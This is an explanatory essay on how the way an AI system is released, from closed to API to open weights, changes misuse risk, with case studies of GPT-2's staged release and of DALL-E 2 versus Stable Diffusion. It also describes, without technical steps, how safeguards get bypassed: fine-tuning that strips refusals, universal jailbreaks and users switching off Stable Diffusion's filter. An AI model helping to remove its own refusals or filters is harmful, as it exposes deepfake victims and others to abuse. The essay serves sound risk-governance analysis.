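# How the way an AI system is released affects the harm it can do

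## Ways of releasing an AI system and how each can change harm

A developer releases an AI system whenever it lets outsiders use the system or get a copy of it. The core of the system is a model, a very large set of numbers (called weights or parameters) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people send questions to the model, or it can put the weights on the internet for anyone to copy. It can also charge for access, ask for identification, or limit the number of users. These choices affect who can use the model, how many people can use it, and whether the developer can stop them later, but they don't change what the model is able to do.

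Since 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, AI researchers have disagreed about how much the way a system is released affects the harm it does. The same model might do little damage if only a few hundred vetted testers can use it, and a good deal of damage as a free app with a hundred million users. But restricting access might make little difference if the people without access can find something as good elsewhere.

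### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options from fully closed to fully open. The examples below show how each system was first released, even if access has since changed. GPT-2, for example, has long been free to download.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a paper and some chosen samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
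| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website, with the model on the provider's computers | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | Use through a connection that other software can call | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the volunteer research group BigScience |

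The biggest difference in the table is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. While the model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can read requests, limit how many each user sends and close accounts, but by default it can do none of this once people have the weights.

Later classifications draw finer distinctions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates an API that only answers requests from one that also allows fine-tuning (further training on the user's own examples). This matters because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when the weights stay private.

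Developers can separately decide who gets access, which is called gating, whether they offer a system through hosting, an API or downloads. Gating works poorly for downloads. Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case in February 2023, and about a week later the weights were circulating online, as Brammer (2023) recounts in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* Brammer's working group of developers and researchers judged that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens, while the risk of reinforcing social bias rises and falls. For part of this assessment, the group relied on its collective judgment because it lacked data.

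### Two meanings of staged release

"Gradual or staged" fits the list a little awkwardly because it describes how an outsider's access changes over time, while the other five levels describe that access at a given moment. The phrase has also changed in meaning. In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size, releasing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studying possible misuse between releases.

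Developers now usually use "staged release" to mean giving a single model to a small group of users first. Google says it starts with internal testing, moves to trusted outside testers and then opens the model to "a small portion of our user base", as quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Google may also phase in countries and languages, and it does additional testing before releasing a product to anyone under 18. The Index found that seven developers disclose their release stages.

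A developer can stage a release by size, publishing smaller models before larger ones, or by users, giving the same model to more people over time. Staging by size gives imperfect evidence about the largest model, since worrying abilities may appear only at that size, and if each model is released as a download, the developer cannot withdraw it. Staging by users tests the actual model, usually on the provider's own computers, where the provider can halt the release. However, trusted testers differ from the people who use a free product, and a few thousand of them may never produce the misuse that one person in a million would attempt.

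In both cases, how much a stage helps depends on what people do with the time. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

### Available and usable

Even if a model is available to everyone, some people may be unable to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's availability from its accessibility, meaning whether people can use it in practice. They group the obstacles into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, APIs and the skill a user needs) and utility (such as whether the model works in the user's language).

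Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open-weight models of early 2025. Anyone could download it, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that it fits on a USB stick, but running it takes expensive hardware. At reduced numerical precision, it needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which then cost about $25,000 each. At its original precision and with the longest inputs, it needs twelve, which cost about $300,000 in total, not including servers. By contrast, outsiders cannot download the model behind ChatGPT, but anyone who can type can use it.

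That ease also helps people with bad intentions. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who used ChatGPT to help plan the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on January 1, 2025. Solaiman attributes this use of ChatGPT to the product's simplicity rather than to any special power of the model. The case shows that an attacker chose an easy tool, but the attack might have succeeded without one.

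The hardware barrier is also lower than the price of chips suggests, because other companies run open-weight models and charge customers by use. According to Solaiman and colleagues, in early 2025 it cost about $5 to send a million tokens (fragments of words) to Llama 3.1 405B and $16 to receive a million back, compared with $10 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Customers of such a service don't need to buy chips, but the company running the model may monitor how they use it.

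### An accounting of misuse

A simple product keeps these effects apart:

**harm from misuse = users × share who misuse × attempts per misuser × success rate × severity**

Misuse here means intentional harm, not accidents or incompetence, as in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). The formula resembles others in risk analysis. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Splitting the number of attackers into the number of users and the share who misuse the system shows the two quantities that a release decision affects first.

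Making a service free can increase harm even if the model stays the same, because more people use it. In a hypothetical example, a service has one million users, and one in 10,000 of them tries to commit fraud with it. Each fraudster makes 20 attempts a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $5,000 of damage. That gives 100 fraudsters, 2,000 attempts, 20 successes and $100,000 of damage a year. If the service becomes free and grows to 50 million users while everything else stays the same, the damage rises to $5 million a year.

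Changing one of these factors usually changes others. Charging for access reduces the number of users, and charging per token also reduces the number of attempts at misuse, because it makes spam and other bulk abuse expensive. But a fee may mostly drive away casual and curious users, while fraudsters who expect a profit will pay it. If a fee removes 90 percent of users and the share who misuse the system rises fivefold, the harm falls by only half.

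A waiting list alone only slows the growth in users, but vetting applicants also lowers the share who misuse the system. An easy interface increases the number of users and probably raises the success rate for people without technical skill, because some steps no longer require a programmer. Monitoring and account bans reduce attempts per misuser, and the prospect of a ban may deter some people from starting. Rate limits also reduce attempts, but less selectively, by capping the number of requests each user can send. Releasing the model's weights removes most of these controls, because people who run the model on their own computers have no account to ban and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

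Safeguards such as refusals and filters act on the success rate, largely by costing the attacker time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give this a precise form. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *f(t)* the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. Then

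**risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

so the "success rate" of the simple product is really an average over patient and impatient attackers. Suppose an attacker sends *Q* requests a day and must spend *E(r)* days on evasion to get *r* requests answered. The chance of success that the attacker used to reach after *r/Q* days now arrives only after *r/Q + E(r)* days. A plan that needs 300 answers at 10 a day takes 30 days without safeguards. If evasion adds another 30, an attacker with 45 days of patience gives up too early, and an attacker with 90 days does not. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the model's assumptions are false, among them that time is the only route by which the AI system affects risk. Their answer is to set the numbers pessimistically.

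The way a system is released affects the severity of harm less than it affects the other factors. Severity depends mostly on conditions outside the system, such as whether a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

Nearly all of these measures also turn away honest users, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 declined to draw Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting AI capabilities is justified when the potential harm is high, other measures fall short, and the restriction can be targeted narrowly enough.

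Little is known about how much each factor matters in practice. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how unrestricted access to the AI of late 2025 would change each factor. Total risk rose in seven of the nine, and no single factor drove the increase across them. These estimates are rough. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, and a language model playing five invented experts estimated the rest. The model also estimated the humans' scenario, where the humans expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times larger. The paper advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

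The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. Opening or restricting access to an AI system changes the number of attackers, so release affects harm through one of the quantities that experts find hardest to estimate.

### What the product leaves out

An AI system can do harm without anyone intending it. A person may act on a wrong answer about a medicine, or a company may ship insecure code that a model wrote. The amount of accidental harm depends on how many people rely on the system, not on the small share of users with bad intentions. Screening out criminals does not prevent these accidents, and a waiting list helps only to the extent that the developer uses the time to find faults.

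The product is also a snapshot. Success rates and severity depend on what defenders have managed to do by the day of release, and defenders can use the same model. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, a system that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for the people who repair them. If those people get it first, attackers arrive later to fewer open flaws. (How long such a head start should last is a question for formal models of timing.)

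A launch that wins many users also presses competitors to launch sooner and check less. Brammer calls this a race to the bottom and expects it at the highest levels of access, assuming that the winner takes all. Restricting access has a different weakness, because excluded users look for substitutes. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, keeping a leading model from the public gives only months of protection.

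Forecasts of harm can be wrong, so it matters a great deal whether a developer can reverse a release. Meta pulled the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of its launch, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who has released a model's weights for download can stop handing out new copies but cannot revoke the old ones, which people can pass on. Even the release of a hosted system is only partly reversible, because withdrawing the system does not remove what users have already made with it.

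How much harm a developer can prevent by withdrawing a model also depends on how quickly somebody notices the need. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats every refusal, suddenly appears. With their example settings, risk took three months to reach a dangerous level, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days from start to finish.

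### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. It excludes harm that people would have done anyway by other means. Kapoor and colleagues apply this idea to open models, comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk for most of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available.

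A release can add marginal risk without adding a new capability. If a model has been available only through an API that programmers use, and its developer adds a free text box, people who could not use the model before now can. A test that compares only the abilities of the two products would miss any risk that comes from these new users.

The main difficulty is choosing a baseline for comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines and sometimes compare their models with those of competitors. Microsoft's safety framework, for example, considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes this practice because it makes one company's assessment depend on the risks that other companies tolerate.

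Microsoft's position has some merit, since withholding what everyone already has protects nobody. But comparing each model only with earlier ones can hide how much risk has built up. If each new model adds 5 percent to the risk from those before it, each release looks minor, yet after twenty releases the risk is about 2.65 times its starting level. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in a given year, would show the total increase, but it would also blame the twentieth developer for risk that the first nineteen created. No baseline seems to avoid both problems.

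### Why a developer's surprise matters

Before launching an AI system, a developer has to guess who will use it and what they will do with it. The developer uses that guess to decide how many people to employ to review reports, how much traffic its monitoring must handle, which languages its filters cover and how hard testers should try to break those filters.

Suppose a developer expects one million users, and automated monitoring flags one account in a thousand. A team that can review 1,000 accounts can check every flagged account. If ten million people use the system instead, the same team can check only a tenth of the flagged accounts, and misusers who would have lost access keep using the system. The number of attempts per misuser therefore rises with the number of users.

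The success rate may also rise. Clymer and colleagues note that a larger public finds more ways around safeguards, and that people who mean no harm discover and share jailbreaks that the few malicious users can copy. If users increase tenfold while attempts per misuser and the success rate each double, harm is forty times the forecast. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a growing user base also adds new languages and regions, where a provider may have few resources for monitoring.

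A developer that overestimates how many people will use its system is left with some idle staff and computers. A provider can limit the damage from a bad forecast by capping the number of accounts. In a free public launch, the number of users depends on how many people sign up. OpenAI launched ChatGPT this way in late 2022 and was surprised by how many people used it.

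## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. The lab had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in fluent English. About half of its attempts were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on highly technical subjects.

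OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the lab: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People were already doing all of this by hand. The lab feared that with a machine each attempt would take less work, so the same number of people could make many more attempts.

OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of the model, but withheld the other three, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

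The decision was partly symbolic. In his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane describes how staff tried using the model to write fake news about Theresa May and urged each other not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. A senior member of the lab told him that they also wanted to practice withholding a model before a more dangerous one came along. Timing mattered too, because OpenAI expected other labs to release similar models without much ceremony. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use of such a system.

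### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It first called this a staged release in May, when it released a second, larger model and announced a plan to release the rest over time.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
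| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August 20 | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | The final report and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI waited between releases to see how people used the smaller models before it decided about the next one. In that time, outside researchers could study the larger models and build detectors, and the public could get used to the idea that a fluent article might have no human author. In May the lab listed what it weighed before each step, including ease of use, evidence of misuse and how soon others might publish a copy, but it did not set a level of misuse that would stop the releases.

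Four universities and institutes partnered with OpenAI to study the unreleased models. Under the standard agreement, they reported to OpenAI every four weeks and submitted papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, arguing that auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

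### How convincing readers found the text

The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), includes results from two of the four partners. One was Cornell University, where Sarah Kreps worked with Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch to study whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2.

In their first experiment, a person picked the most readable three or four of every 20 stories. Readers found the chosen stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time. The figure was about 75 percent for the two larger models, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. But a propagandist who wants thousands of stories would not have time to choose among them, so Kreps and McCain ran a second experiment without human selection.

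OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. The researchers recruited 200 people online for each model. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

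The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although the full model produced a few more stories with perfect scores (19, against 14). Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Nobody in the second experiment suspected that a machine had written the text.

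OpenAI said in November that the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made it more willing to release the full model. This comparison left out the larger gain in the second experiment, between 355 million and 774 million. Kreps and McCain dated their results October 2019, two months after OpenAI released the 774-million model.

### How well detectors worked

OpenAI's first detector compared the frequencies of words and word pairs in human and machine text. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, it identified text from the smallest model with 88 percent accuracy and text from the largest with 74 percent. When GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, which makes its writing more predictable, those figures rose to 97 and 93 percent. OpenAI made a stronger detector by retraining a language model called RoBERTa, and it reached about 95 percent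 accuracy on text from the largest model.

A detector that is right 95 percent of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine posts. It will flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts will be human. With 99.9 percent accuracy, about one in eleven flagged posts will be human. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy, and concluded that websites would also have to look at other signs, such as how quickly an account posts.

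The detection work also exposed a weakness in releasing the models in order of size. Detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on text from larger models, while those trained on larger models' text worked well on text from smaller ones. Researchers who had only the released model would therefore have built detectors that were less effective against the larger models still to come. In May, OpenAI addressed this by publishing samples from all four sizes, so people could train detectors without having the models.

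### Extremist propaganda and actual misuse

The other partner with results in the report was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute. Its researchers gathered writing from four ideologies: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist magazines and books, and Marxist-Leninist works. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They then prompted each copy with the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and collected about 50 continuations from each.

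Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and a sorting program could largely separate the texts by ideology. Some passages did not fit the ideology, such as one from the white supremacist copy that called for the destruction of Christianity. In a small sample, fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch. However, the detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one group would be grounds for suspicion.

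This showed that extremists could make propaganda with GPT-2, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone. The researchers had only planned a survey of whether readers could tell it from real extremist propaganda.

To find out whether anyone was misusing the model, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and organized hate. It saw people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February, but less often by mid-May. They seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, but no working code or large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that unskilled and moderately skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

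They were more cautious about governments and sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources for misuse and would not discuss their plans on a public forum. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but it had no records of what anyone did with a downloaded copy.

### The copies

Delaying a model's release limits access only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of the groups known to have built similar models held back the largest versions for a time.

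In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model for writing fake news. They published the training code but sent the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. Shevlane reports that the lead author checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a copy of the full model and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 of computing power, which Google provided free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he says the training took about a week on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's.

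OpenAI told Leahy more about its fears of disinformation, but he still leaned toward release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that labs would one day need to be able to hold back a dangerous system without ridicule. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. *Addendum*, his follow-up post, reports that it scored 43.79 on a standard test of predicting text, where lower is better, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2.

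The delay effectively ended on August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that performed almost as well as the original (*OpenGPT-2*). Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling. They adapted Grover's training code and estimated that a training run cost about $50,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was easier to steer toward a chosen style, including that of an online forum for conspiracy theories.

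Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. For the last eleven weeks, OpenAI was still withholding its model even though people could get a comparable one elsewhere. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

The number of groups able to make a copy matters as much as how willing each is to publish. If *n* groups each have a chance *p* of publishing in a given month, independently of one another, the expected wait for the first copy is

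**1 / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) months**

If each group has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each month, one group takes 20 months on average. With five groups, the average wait for the first success is about 4.4 months, and with twenty it is about 1.6. Persuading one student to hold back helps, but not for long if many others could do the same work.

OpenAI's restrictions increased that number. The Grover team had asked for access to GPT-2 but was offered too little for its research, so it built its own model. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google had a commercial reason to help, because papers on such models advertised its specialized chips. Companies could stop their employees from publishing, and Nvidia and Hugging Face both held back large models, but nobody had that authority over students at different universities.

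High training costs offer only temporary protection. In a January 2026 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and could now be matched for about $73.

### The dispute over publication

Some researchers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. Reporters had been able to try GPT-2 before most scientists, and the model was a modest advance on existing work by some measures. Shevlane points out that a lab that warns its model has a dangerous new ability is also claiming credit for it. His interviews suggest that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried, though the people he interviewed had an interest in defending the decision.

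A more substantial complaint was that the restrictions hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from making copies. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, made this argument, VentureBeat reported. The Brown students' experience supports it. They repeatedly tried without success to contact GPT-2's creators for technical details, and could not tell whether they had filtered their own data the way OpenAI had. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

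Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop. He contrasted them with physically destructive technologies, which he said society has to restrict because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Zhang also worried that other labs would follow OpenAI's example and that scientists would lose the ability to check each other's claims. He would have accepted a short delay before release, with a fixed end date.

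The Photoshop comparison is weakest on volume. A reader who knows that text can be fake still doesn't know which of a thousand product reviews is fake, and spam does damage even when most people recognize it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to this kind of argument, held that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. If public awareness is the best defense, OpenAI's dramatic announcement probably raised it more than a quiet release would have. The announcement also attracted the forum users whom OpenAI then had to monitor.

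Other defenders cared more about what would follow than about GPT-2 itself. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, took a middle position, saying that the delay achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might be a useful precedent.

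Some evidence supports this. Over the following year, Google and Microsoft each withheld large language models, and Shevlane attributes these decisions to concerns about risk. However, he could not interview the people responsible, and companies have other reasons for not giving away expensive models.

### What the lack of misuse can show

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One would expect this if the delay had worked, but also if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

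Suppose little misuse was 90 percent likely if the model was dangerous and the delay worked, and 95 percent likely if the model was harmless. Someone who thought these two explanations equally likely before seeing little misuse would afterward give them probabilities of about 49 and 51 percent, so the finding would hardly help to choose between them.

The period after August 22 is more informative. By then anyone could download a rough equivalent of the full model, as well as OpenAI's own 774-million-parameter version, which readers found almost as credible. If the delay had been preventing a wave of misuse, some of it should have started to appear before November. OpenAI saw none. It did find that getting GPT-2 to produce convincing messages reliably, without a person checking them, was still difficult. This is a likely reason for the lack of misuse, because a spammer who has to read and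 correct every message saves little by using a machine.

This makes it more likely that GPT-2 was fairly harmless in the hands of ordinary misusers, and less likely that the delay prevented much damage. The evidence is weak, because eleven weeks may be too short to build and run a criminal operation, and forum monitoring would have missed the most capable attackers. OpenAI also could not have known any of this in February. A cautious decision can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small, provided the caution has few drawbacks. Here it delayed outside researchers' access by months and led several groups to spend tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on recreating models that already existed.

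### Why releasing by size lost ground

OpenAI did not repeat the method with its next language model, GPT-3, in 2020. It kept the weights and offered access through an API.

If the Middlebury researchers had found something alarming in October, OpenAI could have withheld the full GPT-2 model but could not have recalled the three smaller ones it had already released. To learn about misuse, OpenAI had to read forums and rely on misusers discussing it there, whereas with an API it could monitor requests directly.

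Hosted access also eased the conflict with researchers. Each GPT-2 partnership had required long negotiations, and every additional partner increased the chance of a leak. An API let many more people experiment with a model without receiving a copy, although they could not examine its inner workings. GPT-3 was at least ten times as expensive to train as GPT-2, so fewer outsiders could respond to restrictions by building their own.

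Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a public API for producing text in bulk could also help unskilled misusers because it would be easy to use.

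## DALL-E 2's waiting list and Stable Diffusion's free download in 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI let a few hundred people try DALL-E 2, a model that turns a written description into a realistic picture. It kept the model on its own computers and took more than five months to open it to everyone. In August, while OpenAI still had a waiting list, the London startup Stability AI published the weights of a similar model, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download.

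Both companies had to consider that people might make fake sexual pictures of real people, or fake photographs of politicians. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that people had done this before with Photoshop and earlier AI tools, but it took skill or time, or the results looked wrong. The new models removed most of that effort.

### How OpenAI opened DALL-E 2

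In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2. One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI took the advice and began with about 400 people, including its own staff and board members.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Change in the rules |
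|---|---|---|
| April | About 400 people | No commercial use, no sharing of realistic faces |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Same limits on faces |
| June | Same weekly invitations | Users may share realistic faces of invented people |
| July 20 | A million people from the waiting list, over some weeks | Users may buy credits and sell their pictures |
| September 20 | Invited users | Users may upload and edit photos of real faces |
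| September 28 | Anyone who signs up | No waiting list |
| November 3 | Also developers, through an API | Developers may build DALL-E into their own apps |

OpenAI had also filtered the training data. It ran classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images and removed those flagged as sexual or violent. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company preferred to remove too much, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the images, most of which did not break any rules.

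To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, but when asked for "a ceo" it drew almost only men. The filters had removed more pictures of women than of men, making the word "woman" 14 percent rarer in the captions and "man" 6 percent rarer. OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. If a classifier gave an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data and a 20 percent chance of coming from the filtered data, the image counted four times (0.8 / 0.2).

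The first figures on misuse came after users had made 3 million images. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that fewer than 0.05 percent of downloaded or shared images were flagged as possibly breaking the rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags, or at most about 15 violations per 100,000 such images, and OpenAI closed the accounts involved.

This is a low rate, but OpenAI had hand-picked many of these users, and the figure excludes any violations its monitoring missed. Even a low rate adds up in a large service. By late September, people were making 2 million images a day. If they had downloaded all of them and broken the rules as often as these earlier users, there would have been up to 300 confirmed violations a day.

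At the start of the preview, OpenAI asked users not to share realistic faces. By June it had replaced this request with a technical block on pictures of public figures and a measure meant to ensure that generated faces belonged to nobody real, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reports. Early users also flagged biased pictures, so OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter" that mention no race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in an internal test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

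If OpenAI kept to 1,000 invitations a week, it had admitted fewer than 10,000 people to DALL-E 2 by July 20, when it began inviting a million. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) set the price at $15 for 115 prompts, beyond a small free allowance, and the rules still banned violent, adult and political images. In September, OpenAI told users that new ways of detecting misuse let it accept photos of real faces, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). Eight days later, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited real-world use with making the filters more robust, but it gave no new rate of violations, so outsiders could not tell how much the filters had improved.

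### Stable Diffusion's release

Stability AI built Stable Diffusion with researchers at the software company Runway and LMU Munich, and with two volunteer groups, EleutherAI and LAION. The company also released the model in stages. More than 10,000 testers used it through the chat service Discord, making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers on August 10 and to everyone on August 22, as ActuIA reported.

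The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records a reported leak of the weights on the forum 4chan during the twelve days before the public release. Users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" (Mind Matters, 2022).

Two measures were meant to limit misuse after Stable Diffusion's public release. One was a license that allowed commercial use but made each user responsible for using the model ethically and legally. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) lists some of the forbidden uses, such as breaking the law, generating false information and giving medical advice. Stability AI had little hope of enforcing these terms against somebody running the model at home.

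The other measure was a filter that checked finished pictures for unwanted content. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust the filter's settings. Users could also turn it off by editing the code. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that neither measure was a substantial barrier, and they found no report that the test phase had looked for ways to make fake sexual images of real people.

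Stable Diffusion was only about 4 gigabytes and ran on a good home graphics card. Within six days of its release, Willison found a web interface that people could run on their own machines, instructions for running the model on a Mac, and a Photoshop plugin in development. Users could also turn a crude sketch into a detailed picture with the same composition, which Willison had never managed with text prompts in DALL-E.

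The same freedom to adapt the model made abuse easier. Early misuse mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, researchers released DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model what a particular person looks like from three to five photos. After that, anyone with a few pictures online could become a target. Developers later built dozens of "nudify" apps that required no technical skill.

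### Evidence of abuse

Kamachee and colleagues collect several organizations' estimates of the growth in fake sexual images. ActiveFence, which tracks online abuse, estimated that forum threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023. In September 2023, the research company Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 services that produce these images. Most of the victims are women and girls.

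The main figures on child abuse material come from hotlines. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American one, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These include grooming guides and nudify apps as well as images. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that it discovered 26,362 percent more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. An increase that large probably means the starting number was very small.

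None of these figures is a count of all the images people made. Reports and discoveries also rise when more people are looking, and most of the figures do not show which model made an image. Kamachee and colleagues therefore link the images to open models through other studies, which found that Stable Diffusion and a later family of models called Flux were the main tools. The rise in such different measures is strong evidence of a large increase after 2022, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much of the increase came from Stable Diffusion's release.

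### Separating weights, training data and safeguards

DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. OpenAI hosted its model, filtered sexual images out of the training data and enforced its rules. Stability AI published weights trained on loosely filtered web images, with a filter that users could remove.

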